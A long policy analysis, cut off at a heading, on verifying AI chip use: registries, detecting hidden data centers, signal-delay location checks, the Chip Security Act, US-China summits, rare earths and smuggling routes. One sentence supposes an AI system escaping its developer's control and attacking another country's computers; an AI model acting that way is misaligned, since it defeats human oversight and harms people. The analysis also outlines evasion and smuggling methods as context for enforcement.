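Chip accounting is a form of stocktaking. In a hypothetical case, a factory reports that it finished a million AI chips in a year, and inspectors try to find them all.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Finished at the factory | 1,000,000 |
| Failed testing and destroyed | 30,000 |
| Found in inspected data centers | 925,000 |
| In transit or in registered warehouses | 35,000 |
| Missing | 10,000 |

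Although only 1 percent of the chips are missing, a single buyer who had them all could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days if they are H100s, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. That is the most computing the proposed agreement to stop superintelligence would allow for a single training run. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same buyer about 290 days. An agreement with a stricter limit can therefore tolerate fewer missing chips.

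The world's actual balance is much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Those chips are probably scattered, since a million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts.

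Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where the chip is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold 3 million chips, or about 15 percent of the total, though it was only looking for large sites.

A registry would keep the count up to date. Each chip would get a unique identity at the factory, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips as usable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. It rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no scientific advance. Analysts can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes.

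A registry would show that a chip had gone missing but not where it went. Someone would also have to check that chips listed as scrapped had been destroyed. Chips sold before the registry began would be in it only if their owners declared them.

### Looking for hidden data centers

Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by the heat they give off. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its operator usually removes the heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only about 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

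Smaller clusters are much harder to recognize. The descriptions in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times assume the same chip speed as before.

| Cluster size | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for a building that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days |
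| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

Satellites could help enforce a limit near 10^26 FLOP, since reaching it takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. They would be little use for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster that looks like a supermarket in satellite images could exceed it in a month.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

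Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for data centers, which use a lot of power day and night, while most offices and shops use less after closing. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. U.S. officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A government hiding a data center could also withhold or falsify the utility's records. Ansari considers power monitoring usable now for finding large facilities, but he found no published study of how often inspectors would mistake other work for AI training.

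These methods work best on facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as training gets cheaper and inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. Yet the eight sets of proposals they reviewed focus more on monitoring known facilities.

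### Inspecting declared data centers

Inspectors at a declared data center can count the chips and compare them with the registry. This needs no new technology, and nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. It takes a lot of people, but they don't have to test every chip. If an operator has replaced 1 percent of its chips with dummies, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one dummy (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The visit has to be a surprise, or the operator can borrow chips from somewhere else for the day.

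Knowing a chip's location doesn't show whether it was used to train a forbidden model. To let inspectors check past training, a developer could save copies of the model's weights at intervals during the run, along with a record of the data. Inspectors would repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the weights match. They could then confirm how the developer trained the model without repeating the whole run. Researchers have described several versions of this method, but Ansari still lists it among those that need research, partly because a developer might design data or code to fool the check.

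Inspectors could look for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with readings from power meters, since repeating the declared work doesn't reveal what else ran on the same chips. Suppose the meters show that 10,000 H100s ran at full power for 90 days, but the declared jobs account for only 70 of them. The unexplained 20 days are enough for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The comparison depends on an estimate of how much power each job should have used, and a small secret job could fall within that estimate's margin of error.

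### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 600 kilometers away.

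A server in Singapore can check whether a chip is across the border in Malaysia, where it should be, by timing the chip's reply to a message. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the reply will take at least 17 milliseconds, however good the connection. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it look closer. A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, because a bad network could also cause the delay.

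Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari relies on, think chipmakers could verify chips' locations with software alone, using several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term. Making it secure against a state that physically holds the chip needs more research, since someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another device near the server and make the chip appear to be there.

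Location checks can't show what a chip is computing or who is renting it. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check while a customer in Shanghai used it over the internet. If the owner disconnects a chip, the checks show only that it has stopped responding.

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this tracking and monitoring. *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (Szkutak, 2025) describes a program that monitors chips' performance and can use communication delays to estimate which country they are in. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes business news, customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia says it has no remote "kill switch". A smuggler would not install it, so the software can't enforce export controls unless the seller or the government makes it compulsory.

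### Chips that report or limit their own work

The most ambitious methods would make the chip itself keep records or block forbidden work. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software could tamper with them. Ansari describes two stronger designs.

In one design, by James Petrie, the chipmaker scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the AI chip. Each holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless the owner has received a new digital license. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the system would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of those in an H100. The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it checks everything going in and out. If someone opens the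 case, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

Neither design is ready for use, and Ansari rates the methods a treaty would need most as the least mature. He cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. If work began in January 2027, the system would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip production may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to require the features everywhere.

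No chip can resist every attack by a state that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari thinks resistance to every attack is the wrong standard, since opening thousands of chips one at a time is impractical and would leave evidence for inspectors to find. He worries more about someone secretly changing the design at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six "layers" of verification, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

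| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the supplier; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts repeat some declared work and check that the total matches the readings | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
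| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

They give no development times in years, but they consider whistleblower programs ready to set up. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Unlike new chips, some versions of network taps and sensors could be added to existing data centers.

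The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but they may be weakest in authoritarian countries, where an agreement needs them most. An engineer who reports a secret military project there risks much worse than losing a job. Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so even all six layers might miss a small group running a stolen model.

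### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

American companies design most AI chips, so Washington could extend tracking to data centers in most of the world by making tracking features a condition of export. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would start with tracking chips' location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves as methods the bill would accept.

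The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose the method, and one option is "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. This matters because an operator with a month's notice can retrieve chips it has lent to someone else. This version also requires only techniques that are already feasible when the bill becomes law, which would include delay-based location checks but not chips that measure or limit their own training runs.

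The annual defense bill awaiting a House vote on December 8 includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the bill's provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

In 2025, Nvidia opposed a requirement to build location tracking into its products, according to Tom's Hardware. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could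 Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster has an interest in making the bill sound practical, but Nvidia's own location software supports his account.

Nvidia seems to be moving toward some compulsory tracking. *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company will require certain foreign customers to accept it. The next day, December 3, members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

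Location tracking would fill a large gap in chip accounting, but the act would provide only part of what an AI agreement needs. The U.S. government would learn more about where exported chips are, but not what models they are used to train. Other governments would learn nothing about chips in the United States.

### Why buyers may distrust monitored chips

A foreign buyer can't easily tell a chip that reports its location from one that also copies secrets or shuts down on command. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume selling its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into it. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

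Two weeks later, Fortune (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that U.S. authorities had been hiding location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. The trackers, some the size of a smartphone, were usually in the packaging and were not part of the chips' design. Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*. The report and Nvidia's denial can both be true, but Chinese buyers had learned that U.S. officials would tamper with a shipment without telling the customer.

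China's suspicion may also have been convenient, since Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the worry is reasonable. Ansari notes that remote shutdown would concentrate power over important infrastructure in a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States. A hospital network in Brazil or India could object for the same reason as a Chinese AI lab.

Letting both sides inspect the design could reduce the distrust. Baker and colleagues want open designs for the security parts of chips, so that engineers from any country can look for backdoors. Buyers would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. They could take random chips from a shipment, scan the circuits and compare them with the published plans, but researchers still have to develop a reliable way of doing this. Checking an entire H100 would be a huge job, so it would be better to start with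 a small, separate security chip.

Devices outside the chip may be easier for rivals to accept. American and Chinese engineers could build a network tap together and take apart samples chosen by either side. They could then randomly assign the remaining units to the two countries, so that neither side could send the other a batch with hidden flaws. The device could do its analysis inside the data center and report only whether the work matched the declaration, keeping the model and the data private.

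Separating monitoring from control would also help. A location check doesn't require the ability to switch off a chip, and leaving that ability out would remove the feature buyers have most reason to fear. However, a violator could then keep using its chips until other countries found a way to punish it. If an agreement does include remote shutdown, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve a shutdown. Petrie and his co-authors propose a similar rule for licenses, which would require the agreement of a majority or all of a group of governments.

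Joint inspection could plausibly work for both sides, but the U.S. couldn't establish it through export rules alone. Those rules can require a monitoring device in a Malaysian data center that buys Nvidia chips, but putting one on a Huawei chip in China would require China's consent, and China would want the same access in return. OpenAI and Google would then have to run their most valuable models next to equipment that Chinese engineers had helped design.

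## What the leverage has bought in diplomacy, and how others push back

Since 2025 the U.S. government has used access to AI chips to get foreign investment, sales of American technology, a share of Nvidia's revenue and promises to keep the chips away from China. None of the published terms requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to limit what it trains.

| Arrangement | What the other side gets | What Washington asked for |
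|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | Investment in American data centers; protection against diversion |
| Saudi Arabia, May 2025 | Chips for a state-owned AI company | Investment; security and reporting |
| H20 sales to China, August 2025 | Export licenses | 15 percent of the revenue |
| European Union, August 2025 | A cap on most U.S. tariffs | $40 billion in AI chip purchases; rules against technology leaks |
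| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | Less reliance on China; protection of sensitive technology |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Export licenses | 25 percent of the chips' value; limits on volume and users |

### The Gulf deals

The largest deals came from President Trump's trip to the Gulf in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, along with 500,000 AI chips a year. If all of them were Nvidia B200s, one year's deliveries would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Reuters reported that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

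In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home. It also agreed to align its security rules with Washington's. The Saudi deal consisted of agreements between companies that included over $80 billion in AI investment. Two months later, CNAS noted that the details of both deals, including the security measures, were still being worked out.

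In early November 2025 Trump said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States," according to The Washington Times (2025). About two weeks later the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of those chips each to G42 and to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but gave few details.

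With 35,000 of these chips, either company could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, so what it trains matters as much as whether the chips stay where they are. G42 signed voluntary safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, but the department published nothing that tied the American approvals to them.

American pressure has worked in the Gulf when the aim was to push out Chinese suppliers. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. This shows that a rich buyer will accept costly conditions to get American technology. But a duty to test models would continue for years and be much harder to check than the removal of Huawei equipment, which an inspector can confirm by looking in a server room.

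### The AI exports program and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, encourages companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government can help with loans and diplomacy. The packages must include cybersecurity measures and comply with export controls, but the order sets no condition about the buyer's own safety rules.

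In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries that kept digital taxes, laws or regulations he considered discriminatory toward American technology companies. The threat was broad enough that it could cover the European Union's AI Act, one of the few binding laws on catastrophic risk from AI.

Washington has also supported some cooperation on model testing. Its technology agreements with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025 provided for CAISI to work with those countries' AI institutes. These countries could already buy American chips, so they didn't have to agree to the cooperation to get them.

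Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026.

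The group includes several of the governments that a chip-for-safety agreement would need. However, its declaration is nonbinding and covers dependence on untrusted suppliers and leaks of sensitive technology. A future administration could add safety standards, but some members joined to get more chips and might resist new conditions.

### A share of the revenue from China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China. The government had stopped those sales four months earlier for security reasons. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for license applications.

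For the H200, the administration instead charges the importer a 25 percent tariff when the chips stop in the United States for testing on their way to China. If Nvidia sold 500,000 H200s to China this way at $30,000 each, the government would collect $3.75 billion, about 16 times BIS's annual budget.

Such payments don't make the chips less dangerous. They also give the government a financial reason to keep allowing sales, since a president who stopped them over a safety violation would lose the money.

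So far there has been little money to give up. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that the licensed chips still weren't moving. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" from China to its effort to build its own chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

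### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two leaders also discussed Nvidia's H200 chip. As Stan reported, they signed nothing on AI.

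Before the September summit in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi publicly urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had also held an AI dialogue. It was the first under Trump, though the two countries had held similar talks in Geneva in 2024.

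The September summit produced two measures on AI, and the two governments' texts largely match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces the same measures, according to the passages in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

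A channel could be useful if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in the other country. The developer's government could explain that the attack was not deliberate and share technical details to help stop it. But the agreed sentence doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

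CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair for the AI measures, which commit both sides to talk but do not restrict any developer.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Reports from the third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, made it sound more ambitious. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) bases its headline on an NBC interview in which, according to the article, Trump said both leaders thought minimum guardrails would be good but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026) reports similar remarks about moderate AI rules but says Trump made them to Fox News. The White House's *ICYMI*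 (2026) promotes a Fox News interview from Shenzhen, and its title lists "Super Intelligence" among the topics.

The Chinese government's account doesn't mention guardrails. In the English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), says the same about AI. The guardrails are therefore known only from Trump's description of a conversation, and nobody has published a rule that either country could break.

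The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. The Chinese accounts don't mention military AI, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The idea had a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, but the word "major" leaves room for smaller autonomous attacks. Earlier in 2026 the U.S. government had refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons.

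On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) says he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. This opposition can be consistent with his remarks in the interviews if he wants only a loose understanding with China, but it makes a binding treaty less likely.

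| Summit | What the governments' texts contain on AI | What only one side has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No signed agreement | Trump: talk of "standard guardrails" |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel, in both texts | The White House: agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call, in the Chinese account, to coordinate on risks and keep AI under human control | Trump: "minimum guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions |

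### Whether the chip controls made a difference

The new controls on renting chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, a few days after BIS released them. China's position on AI safety doesn't seem to have changed when the chip controls did, which suggests that the controls don't strongly affect talks on the subject. Washington loosened its policy on the H200 in January and tightened the rules on rented chips in November, yet Xi called for AI to stay under human control both in September and in Shenzhen. The Biden agreement on nuclear weapons also came while strict chip controls were in force.

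Officials don't seem to have tried trading chips for safety commitments. The Next Web reported after the May summit that both governments had put chips and rare earths in the same negotiation, but the published accounts don't link chips to AI safety. Washington also had little to offer, because China was hardly buying the H200 and Bessent said Trump would not license anything better.

The controls may still have made Chinese leaders more willing to discuss limits, or more suspicious of American proposals, in ways the published accounts don't show. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage," according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was talking about the whole relationship, but "unilateral absolute advantage" describes fairly well what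 some supporters of chip controls want.

Bessent said a continued American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A government that sees its lead as its main protection has little reason to bargain any of it away. So far, the controls have made no visible difference to what the two countries have agreed on AI, mostly because Washington has used them for other purposes.

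### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

China has used its own chokepoint, rare earths, more directly. Manufacturers need these metals to make strong magnets for cars, weapons, and the precise motors in chipmaking machines. In October 2025 China used its control of them to force Washington to suspend an export control.

The dispute followed a BIS rule that closed a gap in the Entity List, which had let listed companies avoid the restrictions by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS added their stakes together, so a chip distributor owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would need licenses too.

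BIS published the rule on September 30. Nine days later China announced new rare earth controls that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese license to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China would also review case by case any use of the materials in making advanced chips. A Dutch or Taiwanese company could therefore need permission from both the Chinese and U.S. governments.

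Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, then agreed to a truce with Xi in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, also for a year, and lowered some tariffs. Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, told PBS NewsHour that the agreement was a truce in a long-running trade war that would continue well into 2026.

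The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until January 10, 2027. The wider truce expires the same day, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce.

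China made matching concessions for the same two months. It extended its suspension of a ban on selling goods with military uses to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on 11 others. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could extend the truce there.

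The truce didn't settle the supply problem. The White House said in September that the two countries were still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths. Xinhua's list of the summit's outcomes doesn't mention rare earths.

China's retaliation has limits, since the November rule on rented chips went ahead during the truce. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the truce. Each country is also trying to stop depending on supplies the other controls. The Pentagon became a major shareholder in the American rare-earth company MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, but new mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build.

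If the United States enforced AI safety rules by cutting China off from chips, Beijing would probably retaliate against American factories. A president would then have to decide whether punishing China for an untested AI model was worth stopping production of cars and missiles. Most other countries have no comparable way to retaliate, so a threat to cut off their chips would be more believable.

### What the allies have at stake

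American controls can also hurt allies whose companies are caught between the United States and China. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have applied to Nexperia too. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

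On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, citing concerns that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The case helps explain why the Dutch government is resisting the MATCH Act, which could also cost ASML sales in China.

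South Korea is vulnerable to U.S. export controls because its memory companies have large factories in China that need American machines and parts to stay competitive. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the companies' standing permission to import this equipment. It later approved annual licenses for 2026, which kept the factories running but left both companies dependent on Washington's approval each year.

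That gives Washington strong leverage over two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. It also gives the companies a reason to buy equipment without American parts when they can. South Korea could plausibly support a safety standard that applied to everyone, but it would be harder to persuade if another license condition meant losing billions of dollars' worth of factories.

Taiwan is the least able to refuse American demands because it relies on American weapons and support against China. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed moving production of half the chips that the United States needs from Taiwan to American soil, and Taiwan's government rejected the idea. But in a trade deal the following January, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and their government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The United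 States capped its tariffs on most Taiwanese goods at 15 percent.

Many Taiwanese see their chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Moving factories to Arizona makes the American supply safer but could weaken that reason. Taiwan's leaders also have to watch what Trump says to Xi. In its account of the Shenzhen summit, Beijing chose to report Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence," which matches long-standing American policy.

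Taiwan can also use its chip industry for its own purposes. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended the limits within days.

### Europe's dependence on American cloud services

According to the research firm Synergy, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, and European providers hold about 15 percent. Europeans have worried for years that American law could reach their data. In 2025 they began to worry more about losing the service altogether.

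In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. The order against Fable 5, which cut off users worldwide in June 2026, gave Europeans a similar example in AI.

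CNAS noted in 2025 that even close allies were calling for AI computing outside American control. The European Union plans to help pay for several "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The French company Mistral is developing its own models and has announced a data center with 18,000 Nvidia chips. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025.

These projects would make it harder for Washington to cut off a European customer overnight. They would do less to reduce U.S. control over new hardware, because both the gigafactories and Mistral would still need American-designed chips. Europe would depend on the United States when it buys chips, as the Gulf states do, rather than every day.

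Greater European independence wouldn't necessarily weaken safety rules. A European developer would still have to follow the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models. American leverage would matter more for safety in countries with no such law.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to set international rules without American leadership. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The document sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

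The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic's signatures still matter, because two of the leading American labs have promised foreign governments some things that Washington has not required. But the signing governments can't enforce those promises by withholding chips, since none of the main chip-producing countries leads the effort.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected a similar idea in Shenzhen four days earlier. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. In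 February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against.

The United States does support Pax Silica and the incident channel with China, but neither would let an inspector examine an American lab. Guterres's framework might, if its oversight were independent, but it would need U.S. cooperation because most of the leading labs are in the United States.

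## Smuggling and China's own chip industry

A threat to withhold chips works only if the buyer can't get enough of them elsewhere. Besides renting chips abroad, Chinese AI companies can get around the U.S. controls by buying Nvidia chips smuggled into China or chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers.

### How the chips reach China

Most known routes run through a company in a third country. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, model two such routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them to China. In the other, a real cloud company outside China buys thousands of chips directly from a server maker or chip company and sends some of them to China. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys.

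Export-controlled chips are sold fairly openly once they reach China, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for them.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts. These numbers are small because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in public records.

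In 2025, under U.S. pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* that in June 2026 customs officers stopped 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components". *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) reports a similar seizure in October. Both shipments were headed elsewhere in Asia.

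### How many chips

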